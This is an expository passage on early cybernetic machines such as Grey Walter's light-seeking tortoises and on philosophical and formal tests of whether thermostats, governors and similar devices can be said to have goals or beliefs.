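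Unlike the cart that steers towards a lamp, the tortoise has a second way of moving when the first fails, so it meets McDougall's demand for variation of means, though crudely. It also reaches the lamp more often because touching an obstacle stops it responding to light for a while. Walter noticed that a tortoise crossing a floor littered with lightweight objects would gradually push them towards the walls, as though it were tidying up.

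### A bright lamp in the hutch

Walter gave the tortoises a hutch with a battery charger and a 20-watt lamp inside. A tortoise with a full battery turns away from the lamp before entering the hutch. As the battery runs down, the valves amplify less, and the same lamp no longer produces a strong enough signal to restart the steering. The tortoise then drives up to the lamp and into the charger, which cuts off its motors. Once the battery is full, the charger releases the tortoise, and the lamp repels it again.

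The tortoise has no part that measures its charge or stores the position of the hutch. The effect depends on how light falls off with distance. If a lamp's brightness at the cell is proportional to 1/*d*², and the tortoise turns away when brightness multiplied by amplification reaches a fixed level, then its turning distance is proportional to the square root of the amplification. A tortoise that turns away two feet from the lamp when freshly charged would turn away at one foot when the first valve amplifies a quarter as much, and at six inches when it amplifies a sixteenth as much.

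The same loss makes the hutch harder to find. Attraction to a distant light depends on both valves. If each amplifies a quarter as much, the whole circuit amplifies a sixteenth as much, and the tortoise can detect the lamp from only a quarter of the distance. This rough calculation fits Walter's admission that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, would run out of power while searching for a light or struggling with an obstacle. Holland found no record that any tortoise completed the whole cycle of running down, charging and leaving. The lamp eventually set fire to the original hutch, and the replacement had a lamp but no charger.

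### Two lamps and a mirror

Walter wanted his model to act like an animal rather than look like one. The qualities he wanted it to have included curiosity, goal-seeking and "free-will in the sense of unpredictability". To demonstrate free will, he started a tortoise at equal distances from two equal lights. Medieval philosophers had imagined a donkey, Buridan's ass, that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The tortoise goes to one light because its photocell faces only one direction at a time and so detects one light before the other. It may later leave that light for the other.

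The tortoise behaves like Loeb's traveller, who walks to one of two lit houses, but like the electric dog, it has no idea of a lamp. An animal that goes to one of two lamps may only be scanning, so its behaviour is poor evidence that it has chosen a destination. Walter knew that a second light cell would let the tortoise hold a straighter course. He thought this would make it a better missile but a worse "animal", because it would no longer search the room or solve the donkey's problem.

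He described the mechanism behind the choice as simple and deterministic. Someone who knew which way the cell was pointing at the start, and had measured everything else carefully enough, could predict which lamp the tortoise would visit first. The choice is unpredictable only to an observer who lacks this information.

Walter discovered the tortoise's behaviour at a mirror by accident. He had added the pilot lamp because the steering sometimes jammed, and he wanted to tell a jam from a response to light. In a 1963 essay, he recalled that one evening a tortoise wandered into the hall of his house, where a mirror was leaning against the wall, and began to make a high squeaking noise. He found it jigging about in front of the glass. The reflection of the pilot lamp had stopped the steering motor, which turned the lamp off. With no light to respond to, the steering started again, the lamp came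 back on, and the cycle repeated.

In *The Living Brain* (1953), reprinted in part in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, Grey Walter described the machine as "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". He added that the same behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness", because the tortoise moved this way only in front of its own reflection. When two tortoises met, each put out its own lamp on detecting the other's, and they moved in a way that was similar to the mirror behaviour but distinguishable from it.

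The circuit gives a reason to doubt this. The tortoise would presumably do the same dance in front of any lamp wired to go off and on with its own, even one on the far side of the room. It responds to a light that changes when its own state changes, and a reflection is only one such light. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup used a stricter test on chimpanzees. He put dye on their faces while they were unconscious, and when they woke and looked in a mirror, they touched the marks. A tortoise could not pass that test, because nothing in it connects the reflection with a place on its own body.

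In his 1963 essay, Walter replied to people who dismissed such behaviour as a trick. He wrote that anyone who thinks free will means more than choosing between equal alternatives, or self-recognition more than a reflex that passes through the surroundings, has to supply a better definition. The machine works well as a test of such definitions, and Gallup's experiment is the kind of improvement Walter was asking for. But a machine can meet a weak definition of self-recognition without recognising itself, and Walter's livelier descriptions tended to blur this difference.

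### What the films and photographs show

Owen Holland, a roboticist who studied the tortoises decades later, checked these descriptions against Walter's unpublished notes, the original circuit diagram, two surviving machines from 1951, and photographs from about 1950. For the photographs, Walter or his helpers fixed a candle to a tortoise's back and left the camera shutter open in a dark room, so the flame traced the tortoise's path. The only known film of Elmer and Elsie is a BBC newsreel from 1950. Holland found that part of it runs at double speed, that one tortoise's response to obstacles was not working, and that someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the last scene, in which the tortoise drives straight into the hutch.

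The photographs are better evidence, though they don't support every claim equally:

| Walter's claim | What Holland found |
|---|---|
| A tortoise explores a dark room in loops | The loops are clearly visible |
| It finds its way into the lit hutch | Two photographs show this, from different sides |
| It gets past an obstacle and then reaches a light | The path shows this, but not that the tortoise ignored the light meanwhile |
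| It keeps a moderate distance from a bright lamp | It circles the lamp, but possibly for another reason |
| It visits each of two equal lights | It does, but no visible light accounts for the second half of its run between them |
| It dances before a mirror | The path looks like repeated approaches and collisions |

A tortoise would circle a lamp if it turned away from bright light, or if it kept losing the lamp and finding it again. Elsie also appeared to circle candles that were probably too dim to repel her. Holland had the circuit diagram and a trace of the path but could not tell which process had produced the circling.

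Another problem with the mirror photograph is that its brightest light is the candle on Elsie's back. The candle burned steadily, so its reflection could not have gone off and on as the pilot lamp's did. The drawing published in 1950 shows a much more irregular movement, and a dance like that may well have happened. But *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reports, at second hand, that people at a Bristol laboratory with working replicas could not reproduce it satisfactorily.

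Holland's overall judgement is favourable. The evidence shows in detail how the tortoises worked, and much of it confirms that they behaved as Walter described. The scanning, the approach to light and the entry into the hutch are well supported, but the regular recharging is not, and the mirror dance remains doubtful.

Other people read far more into the machines than Walter did. *M. speculatrix*, a web page about Elmer, reprints a newspaper story of 25 February 1948 about a robot tortoise that recognised voices, liked women, disliked men and sulked for days if teased. By UWE's dates, Walter had not yet started building one. Boden, in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, repeats a story that a tortoise at a scientific meeting in the 1950s pursued women's legs, presumably because their nylon stockings reflected the light. Holland told Rettschlag that this was almost certainly untrue. The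 French writer Pierre de Latil, who did see the machines, attributed Elsie's restlessness to a "very feminine mood", although he also knew that its circuit was set too sensitively and was draining its batteries.

### CORA and the police whistle

The tortoises did not learn. For that Walter designed a separate circuit, CORA, short for Conditioned Reflex Analogue, which formed an association between two signals such as a whistle and a flash of light. In outline it worked like this:

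1. A microphone picks up the whistle, which at first has no effect on the motors.
2. The circuit prolongs the whistle's signal for a short time, so that some of it remains when the flash arrives.
3. Each time the two signals overlap, the circuit adds a little to a store.
4. When the store passes a threshold, it sets off an electrical oscillation, which serves as the memory.
5. While the oscillation lasts, the whistle alone produces the response to light.
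6. The oscillation slowly dies away unless further pairings renew it.

IEEE Spectrum reports that the association often took between 10 and 20 pairings to form, and that the machine lost it if the whistle kept sounding without the light. Hull's heated tubes could learn from a single pairing, so they could not distinguish a regular sequence from a coincidence. A threshold helps a circuit tell the two apart, especially if its store leaks. Suppose each pairing adds one unit, a tenth of the total leaks between trials, and the threshold is seven units. If the light follows every whistle, the store passes the threshold on the twelfth trial. If the light follows only every second whistle, the store never rises above about 5.3 units, so the circuit never learns.

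Accounts differ on whether Walter ever built CORA into a tortoise. Boden describes CORA as a box on a workbench that Walter connected to a tortoise's circuits, while Walter spoke of a moving model that learned. Rettschlag recounts an experiment in which the tortoise had to get round a stool to reach its hutch. Walter blew a police whistle and kicked the tortoise, repeating this about a dozen times until the whistle alone set off its response to obstacles. He then took the stool away and blew the whistle, and the tortoise dodged as if the stool were still there.

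By the definition used for the other machines, this counts as adaptation only when the whistle actually signals an obstacle. In the empty room, the whistle only sent the tortoise on a detour. Like Pavlov's dogs, the tortoise responded to the signal whether or not the response achieved anything.

Walter next tried to teach the machine that one note of the whistle meant an obstacle and another meant food. The tortoise withdrew into a dark corner or stopped responding, and he described it as sulking or neurotic. He compared the remedies, which included switching the circuits off and cutting the new ones out, to the shock treatment and brain surgery used in psychiatry at the time. The behaviour shows only that two learned responses with opposite effects on the same motors had interfered with each other. It could at most raise the question of whether something similar happens in distressed patients,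 which would have to be answered by studying patients.

### The conditioning machine of 1963

The American psychologists Cautela and Mikaelian thought that earlier conditioning machines had added little to psychology because they learned in one trial and so gave no figures for the course of learning. *A Machine Capable of Being Conditioned* (Cautela and Mikaelian, 1963) described a three-wheeled machine meant to supply such figures. Pressing a button makes it move, as food makes a dog salivate. A beam of light at first has no effect.

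When the experimenter presses the button and flashes the light together, an electromagnet turns the shaft of a variable resistor slightly, which lowers the resistance between the light circuit and the motor. After enough pairings, the light alone drives the machine at full speed, which was Cautela and Mikaelian's standard for successful conditioning. Each flash without the button then raises the resistance by a fifth as much as a pairing lowered it. A machine conditioned by five pairings would need 25 flashes without the button to return to its original resistance.

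The number of trials needed for learning and extinction varied from session to session, and Cautela and Mikaelian compared this to the variability of living things. They attributed it to the battery running down and to changes in the electromagnet's pull as it warmed up or kept some of its magnetism. These causes have no obvious connection to why a dog learns faster on one day than another, so the two cases are alike only in that both vary.

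The machine's imitation of spontaneous recovery is even weaker. A few minutes after extinction, a delayed relay connects the light to a second set of batteries, so the machine moves again when the light flashes. At the end of this stage, it returns to its untrained state. The recovered response comes from a separate part the builders added to produce it, whereas in Krueger and Hull's circuit it came from the cell that stored the learning.

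Cautela and Mikaelian hoped that psychologists might, with enough such additions, discover new laws of behaviour by experimenting on machines alone. But adding a part for each known result gives no reason to expect the machine to predict the next one correctly. Their suggestion that a wiring mistake might produce something nobody had thought of was more plausible, since Walter's pilot lamp had similarly produced unexpected behaviour.

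### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg explored over-attribution through a series of thought experiments. Bactra Review's *Vehicles* remarks that his references oddly omit *The Living Brain*. Four of his simplest vehicles have two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 1. In two of the vehicles, each wheel's speed equals the reading of the sensor that controls it. In the other two, light slows the wheels, and each wheel's speed is 4 minus the reading.

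| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the vehicle does | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, light speeds wheels | 3 | 1 | Turns away, slows as it leaves the lamp | Coward |
| Crossed, light speeds wheels | 1 | 3 | Turns towards the lamp and hits it fast | Aggressive |
| Same side, light slows wheels | 1 | 3 | Turns towards the lamp and stops near it | Loving |
| Crossed, light slows wheels | 3 | 1 | Lingers near the lamp, then turns away | Explorer |

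Swapping two wires is enough to make one of Braitenberg's vehicles seem aggressive instead of cowardly. An observer who could see only its movements might suppose that something much more elaborate had changed. Braitenberg called the general lesson the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Inventing a mechanism that produces some behaviour is easier than working out from the behaviour alone which mechanism produced it, and people who try to do the second tend to guess a mechanism that is too complicated.

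Many mechanisms can produce the same movements, as Holland found with Elsie's circles and as the dispute between Loeb and Jennings over blowfly larvae had shown earlier. Walter had met the same difficulty with his two-cell brain. He observed that an onlooker could identify the first four of its seven states by watching, but would have to interfere with the system to tell whether cell A was driving cell B, B was driving A, or each was driving the other.

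Interfering with the vehicles often helps too. If the cowardly vehicle is aimed exactly at the lamp, both sensors give the same reading, so it drives straight into the lamp at increasing speed, as the aggressive one does. An observer could not tell them apart on that run. If the observer nudges each a few degrees to one side, the aggressive vehicle turns back towards the lamp and the cowardly one veers off. Inferring a mechanism from behaviour is hard, as the law states, but experiments can still rule mechanisms out.

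Invention isn't always easy either. Braitenberg's later vehicles learn, form concepts and anticipate events, but some of these abilities depend on kinds of wire he made up for the purpose. His first few vehicles are easy to build, but they don't show that everything people call a mental quality will turn out to be as simple.

### Mistaken, or correct and cheap

Explaining how these machines move does not by itself show that the mental descriptions of them are mistaken. The cowardly vehicle's two sensors, two wires and two motors explain its movements without any reference to fear. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse might explain the mouse's movements in the same way, but few people would conclude from it that mice are never afraid.

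The other conclusion is that the descriptions are correct but convey little. If "fear" means moving away from something, faster the closer it is, then the vehicle fears the lamp, and very little is needed to be afraid. Walter's challenge to his critics to define their terms better suggests this conclusion. But by this definition, saying that a mouse is afraid means little more than that it ran away, and people ordinarily mean more. A frightened mouse may freeze, stop eating, or avoid the same corner the next day. The vehicle does none of these things, so anyone who took its "fear" in the ordinary sense would make wrong predictions about it.

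Some descriptions of the tortoise also predict its behaviour better than others. "It seeks moderate light" predicts well, because the tortoise will usually still reach the light if someone moves the lamp or puts a box in the way. "It goes home because it is hungry" predicts well only while the hutch has its usual lamp. With a dim bulb in the hutch, a fully charged tortoise should drive in, by Walter's account of the circuit. With a bright lamp at the other end of the room, a tortoise with a failing battery may drive to that lamp instead and stay there until its power runs out.

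## The thermostat, the governor and formal tests of goal-directedness

A room thermostat does less than Walter's tortoises, which could search a room and get round a stool. It can only turn the heating on and off, so philosophers use it as the minimal case when they argue about what has a goal. An older thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other. With the dial set to 20 degrees, the strip closes a switch and turns the heating on when the room cools to 19 degrees, then opens the switch when the room reaches 21. This negative feedback keeps the room near 20 degrees despite open windows and cold nights, so the thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed in the behavioural sense.

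### Three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to say that a machine believes, intends or wants something. He called such a statement legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that even thermostats can have beliefs. The American philosopher John Searle once asked him which ones, and according to Searle's account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy answered that it's too hot in here, too cold, or just right. Gigasquid's *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012) adds that the thermostat's only goal is that the room should be OK.

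These beliefs match the three things a thermostat can do: turn the heating off, turn it on, or leave it alone. They can also be false. Holding a candle under the thermostat turns the heating off even in a cold room, and McCarthy thought it natural to tell a child that the candle had fooled it.

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives several reasons for describing a computer program as having beliefs even when its complete listing is available. The program's current state may be hard to observe, a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to predict anything, and an engineer may find a fault sooner by looking for a false belief than by reading every line. These are good reasons for a large program, but they hardly apply to a thermostat, because anyone who takes off the cover can see whether the strip is touching the contact. McCarthy acknowledged that ascribing beliefs is most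 straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for those whose structure we don't.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, dismissed such talk as metaphor. He argued that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that "no philosophical ice is cut by such examples". His main argument was a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese is locked in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. The person gives written answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of the Chinese. If the right behaviour and the right program are not enough for understanding, a thermostat's switching is poor evidence of belief. Searle also assumed that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so that any theory implying otherwise must be false.

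That starting point assumes what McCarthy denied. The remark about tools doesn't settle the matter either, since people also say that a moth wants to reach a flame, and a moth isn't a tool. But ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy. Someone who believes that a room is too cold may put on a jumper, shut the window or wonder whether the boiler has failed. Saying that a thermostat believes this conveys little more than that its switch is closed. McCarthy could answer that he ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and he refused in advance to consider objections of the form "unless it also does X". On that view a thermostat can have beliefs, but "belief" means much less when applied to it.

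The American philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that consequence and made it part of his theory. To take what he calls the intentional stance is to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In a 1981 essay he argued that to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable in this way. This does not make everything a believer. One could say that a lectern thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts only that it will stay put, which everyone already expected.

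Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artefact that the intentional stance fits. Little about its mechanism ties its states to heat in particular, since with a different sensor and output it could control the water level in a tank. He imagined adding a second way of measuring temperature, an eye that can recognise shivering people and a choice of fuels. With each addition, the mechanism would suit fewer other jobs, and there would be more reason to say that its beliefs are about the warmth of a room. Dennett saw no exact point in this series at which real belief begins.

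### Whether the governor represents speed

Dennett's account leaves open whether a regulator needs an internal part that stands for the thing it regulates. Philosophers have argued about this over the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s. A vertical spindle turns with the engine and carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so that rising arms close it and falling arms open it. If *θ* is the angle between an arm and the vertical, then

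d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*.

Here *ω* is the speed of the engine, *n* the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arm and *r* the friction at the hinge. The first term describes the arm swinging out, the second gravity pulling it down and the third friction slowing it. In a separate equation, the engine's speed depends on the valve and therefore on *θ*. At a steady speed the arms settle where cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²). Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, 53 degrees at 70 turns and 62 degrees at 80. Below about 55 turns they hang straight down.

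In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary governor that works by computation:

1. It measures the speed of the engine.
2. It compares this with the desired speed, and returns to the first step if they agree.
3. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure and calculates how far to move the valve.
4. It moves the valve and starts again.

The imaginary governor needs symbols for the speed, the pressure and the adjustment. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor does the same job without symbols, calculation or separate steps, and he suggested that cognition might work more like Watt's governor than like a computer. He anticipated the objection that the angle of the arms represents the speed, and answered that correlation alone is not representation and that this correlation holds only when the engine is running steadily. If the spindle suddenly jumps from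 60 turns a minute to 80, the arms are at first still at 34 degrees, the angle for 60. He also argued that speed and angle continuously influence each other, and that the equations describe this fully without mentioning representation.

The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, because the linkage uses the angle to set the valve, and this works only because the angle varies with the speed. An engineer explaining why the governor has arms would need to mention this. After a sudden change in speed, the arms lag, so they briefly indicate the wrong speed and the valve responds to it. Bechtel argues that this lag supports his view, because only a representation, not a mere correlation, can be wrong in this way.

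Bechtel seems right about why the device works, but his kind of representation is so minimal that it would not satisfy someone like McDougall, who required awareness of a goal. The angle of the arms represents at most the engine's present speed. No part of the governor represents the target speed, which depends on the weights and lengths of the governor's parts and shifts with the load. An engine driving more looms needs a wider valve opening, so the arms must hang lower, which happens only if the engine runs a little slower. A thermostat does have a separate part for its target, the dial, but a householder sets it.

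### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". By a model they meant something whose states correspond to those of the system, perhaps in less detail. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem does not prove the claim in its title, because it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Suppose that on a cold day either of two heaters would bring a room to exactly 20 degrees. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them controls the temperature perfectly, but its state does not correspond to the weather.

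Virgo and colleagues proved a different theorem. It concerns a regulator and its surroundings that change in separate steps without any randomness. An observer chooses a "good set" of states, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. The regulator is good if there is some group of states, all inside the good set, that the combined system never leaves once it is in the group. In a simple case, the room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat then takes the system through these four states again and again:

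| Heating now | Room now | Room a minute later | Heating a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19° | 20° | On |
| On | 20° | 21° | Off |
| Off | 21° | 20° | Off |
| Off | 20° | 19° | On |

An observer can now assign beliefs to the thermostat. When the heating is on, the room is always at 19 or 20 degrees, so the observer treats "on" as the belief that the room is at one of those temperatures. Likewise, "off" is the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, heats it for a minute and then reads 21 should conclude that it is at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which includes 21. If the reading is 20, the person could conclude that the room is at exactly 20, but the thermostat stays at "on" and so keeps only the belief that it is at 19 or 20, a loss of information that the definition allows.

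Virgo and colleagues showed that every good regulator can be interpreted in this way, as always believing that its goal is met and updating its beliefs consistently. The converse also holds. A step-by-step version of Watt's governor would therefore have a model of its engine in this sense, whether or not the angle of its arms represents speed in Bechtel's sense.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. One of the paper's examples is a doorstop that keeps a door open, which counts as a good regulator and therefore has a model. But the doorstop has only one state, so its single belief never changes, whatever the door does. The theorem does not imply that a regulator contains a part resembling its surroundings. Nor does it imply Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers should begin by building a model. The observer also has to choose the good set and decide what counts as the regulator.

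### Device or agent

Dennett's idea that goals are justified by prediction can be turned into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually acts in the best way to reach it. If the two kinds of description are equally likely at the start, then after some behaviour has been observed

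P(agent) = *A*/(*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability of that behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and *D* is its probability averaged over all the rules.

A simplified thermostat shows how this works. Suppose it detects only "cold" and "warm" and can only turn the heating on or off. There are then four possible rules, and each corresponds to a goal:

| Rule | Goal that produces the same behaviour |
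|---|---|
| On when cold, off when warm | Keep the room near the setting |
| Off when cold, on when warm | Keep the room away from the setting |
| Always on | Make the room as hot as possible |
| Always off | Make the room as cold as possible |

Suppose a system follows its rule, or acts on its goal, 95 per cent of the time, and an observer sees five cold readings, each followed by "on", and five warm readings, each followed by "off". The first rule gives this record a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the other rules make it extremely unlikely. With four equally likely rules, *D* is about 0.15. The four goals give the same figures, so *A* is also about 0.15 and the thermostat has a 50 per cent chance of being an agent. A thousand more readings would not change this. Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as being on a "knife edge" because its two descriptions are about equally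 simple.

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. If the only one is keeping the room near the setting, *A* rises to 0.60 and the chance that the device is an agent rises to 80 per cent.

The same method gives some support to Dennett's claim about richer thermostats. Suppose a thermostat also detects whether anyone is in the room and whether the window is open. It can then encounter eight situations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for when it turns on. If an observer considers only eight goals, and after many readings just one goal and one rule fit everything the thermostat does, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent explanation gains because there are fewer goals than rules, which makes its prediction more specific. This advantage shrinks if the observer gives extra weight to short rules, such as "turn on only when the room is cold and occupied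 and the window is closed".

Orseau and colleagues tried the full method on a triangle that moved around a small computer-generated maze containing four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal, and there were about 10¹⁴ possible rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It counted as a device when it followed the walls, although this looked a little like wanting to avoid them. In another run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, and it counted as an agent only if the calculation allowed for a change of goal.

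### Whether the rule would change

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raised two objections to this approach. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, as a thermostat does, a goal cannot describe them more briefly than a rule does. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, so the method might class it as an agent.

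They propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves in its chosen direction 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right gives it a 70 per cent chance of cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gives it 30 per cent. If the cheese is usually moved to the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it should begin to choose left. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. The formal version of the test also checks that the change disappears when the action has no effect on anything, since there is then no reason to change.

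If a thermostat's heater is replaced with a cooler, the thermostat still closes its switch when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it fails the test. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

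This is close to the older view that a machine's purpose is derived from its designer, but it adds an experiment. Under this test, some animals are in the same position as the thermostat. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies does not change its policy, so it passes only if the larger system includes the natural selection that produced moths. Unlike the thermostat and the moth, Ashby's homeostat changed its own settings when he reversed one of its connections, so at least by the informal version of the test, it counts as an agent even when its designer is left out of the system.

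### Scores for goal-directedness

Later work has tried to measure how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. To allow for incompetent agents, it considers every level of success from perfect to hopeless. Each prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success.

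Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and a thermostat makes the correct choice with probability *p*. Its score for one choice is then

ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

A thermostat that is always right scores ln 2, or 0.69. One with dirty contacts that is right four times in five scores 0.19, and one that switches at random scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues give the same figures for a mouse choosing between two squares. A thermostat that is always wrong also scores 0.69, because assuming that it avoids the set temperature predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

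The score measures evidence for a goal, so it depends on the conditions of observation. A thermostat stuck at "on" scores zero in the room just described, because it is right half the time. In a house that is always too cold, it scores 0.69, the same as a working thermostat. The score also depends on the choice of variables. If the goal may concern the switch instead of the room, the stuck thermostat gets a perfect score for the goal of keeping its switch on. In an experiment with a simulated grid, the score for a known goal fell as the target area grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the system has it as a goal.

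*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead proposes comparing two methods of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. A policy's score is the probability that the more goal-directed method produces it, divided by the probability that the other method does. If the more goal-directed method picks one of the thermostat's four goals at random and the other picks one of its four rules at random, each rule is equally likely under both methods. The ratio is then 1, which favours neither description, as in the simplified version of the 2018 calculation.

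The next table applies three of the tests to four thermostats in a room that is cold half the time. The last thermostat reverses its switch if it detects that turning the heating on makes the room colder.

| Thermostat | Chance of being an agent (Orseau and colleagues, simplified) | Score for keeping the room near the setting (MacDermott and colleagues) | Would change its rule (Kenton and colleagues) |
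|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.69 | No |
| Wired backwards | 50% | 0.69 | No |
| Stuck at "on" | 50% | 0 | No |
| Reverses its own switch | 50% | 0.69 | Yes |

The ordinary thermostat and the last thermostat behave identically as long as the heater works normally. Only an experiment that changes the effect of the heating can tell them apart, which is a good reason to prefer tests that interfere with a device over tests that only record its behaviour.

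Other recent criteria exclude the thermostat by definition. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires every agent to weigh what matters in its present situation, whereas a thermostat only compares a temperature with a setting. This requirement may be sensible for a personal assistant, the kind of system he has in mind, but it doesn't show that the thermostat lacks a goal in any weaker sense.

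Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples show that the scores don't distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has a goal but cannot influence whether it is reached. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns, random movement and perfect pursuit of the black hole look the same. A thermostat connected to an empty fuel tank scores zero, although nothing about the thermostat has changed.

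Their more serious difficulty is telling a goal from a slightly different one. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. A thermostat's goal might be a warm room or only a warm metal strip. The candle shows that it is the strip, because the thermostat lets the room go cold as long as the strip is warm, just as the acoustic torpedoes went for noise-makers instead of ships. But no experiment on an ordinary thermostat could show whether its goal is to keep the strip at a certain temperature or in the shape it takes at that temperature. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

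### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four necessary conditions for agency and argue that each depends on a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

The first condition is a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The thermostat's boundary could enclose only the strip and switch, or the heater as well. Samengo had made a similar point by comparing observers to tailors, who create agents by deciding where to cut. The second condition is that the system must be the source of its own actions. Whether it meets this condition depends on which variables an observer includes in a causal description, and Kenton and colleagues admit that leaving out a variable can change which parts their method identifies as decisions and goals.

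The third condition is a goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 degrees. An observer can say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees. Similarly, a rock can have the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary. Lastly, the system must adapt its outputs to its inputs. The working thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so it is adaptive by one standard but not by another. This is the difference between goal-directed behaviour and adaptation as learning, so at least here the two frames correspond to two questions that people already had reasons to separate.

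Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and offer no formal proof. A sceptic could still take their argument to show that goal-directedness is unreal. If a rock has a goal in some frame, then saying that a thermostat has one reflects the speaker's choice of frame more than anything about the thermostat. This is a more careful form of Taylor's complaint in 1950 that the cybernetic definition let in almost anything. One reply is that motion is relative too, and nobody thinks motion is unreal. A passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. But the comparison also helps the sceptic, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, so observers who use different frames can agree on all the facts. Nobody has such a rule for converting "the thermostat is an agent" between frames, and Abel and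 colleagues leave open how anyone should choose a frame.

The best answer to the sceptic is that the observer chooses the question but not the result. When an observer asks about the temperature of a room that is cold half the time, the working thermostat scores 0.69 and the stuck one scores zero, whatever the observer hopes to find. Virgo and colleagues similarly say of their models that the interpretation belongs to the observer, but the patterns that make it possible are real features of the system.

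Dennett had defended the same position with an example about Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. Such a Martian could correctly calculate the movements of a metal strip in one house's thermostat and the currents in another house's electronic thermostat. Yet it might never notice that both houses will burn more fuel if someone opens a window, as would a third house with a different kind of thermostat. Anyone who knows that all three devices keep a room near 20 degrees can predict this at once. The regularity exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that such a regularity amounts to having a goal, but the disagreement is then about the word "goal", since both sides accept the same facts about the houses.

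This answer also gives a reason for rejecting the goals of the rock and the broken thermostat. The broken thermostat's output stays the same whether the room is cooled or warmed, so its supposed goal predicts nothing except that it is stuck. Nothing a rock does could count against its supposed wish to convince people that it is a rock. The working thermostat's goal predicts how it will respond to an open window, a sunny afternoon and a candle. Abel and colleagues would point out that requiring a goal to make such predictions means choosing a frame, but the choice is not arbitrary for someone who wants to know what a device will do next.

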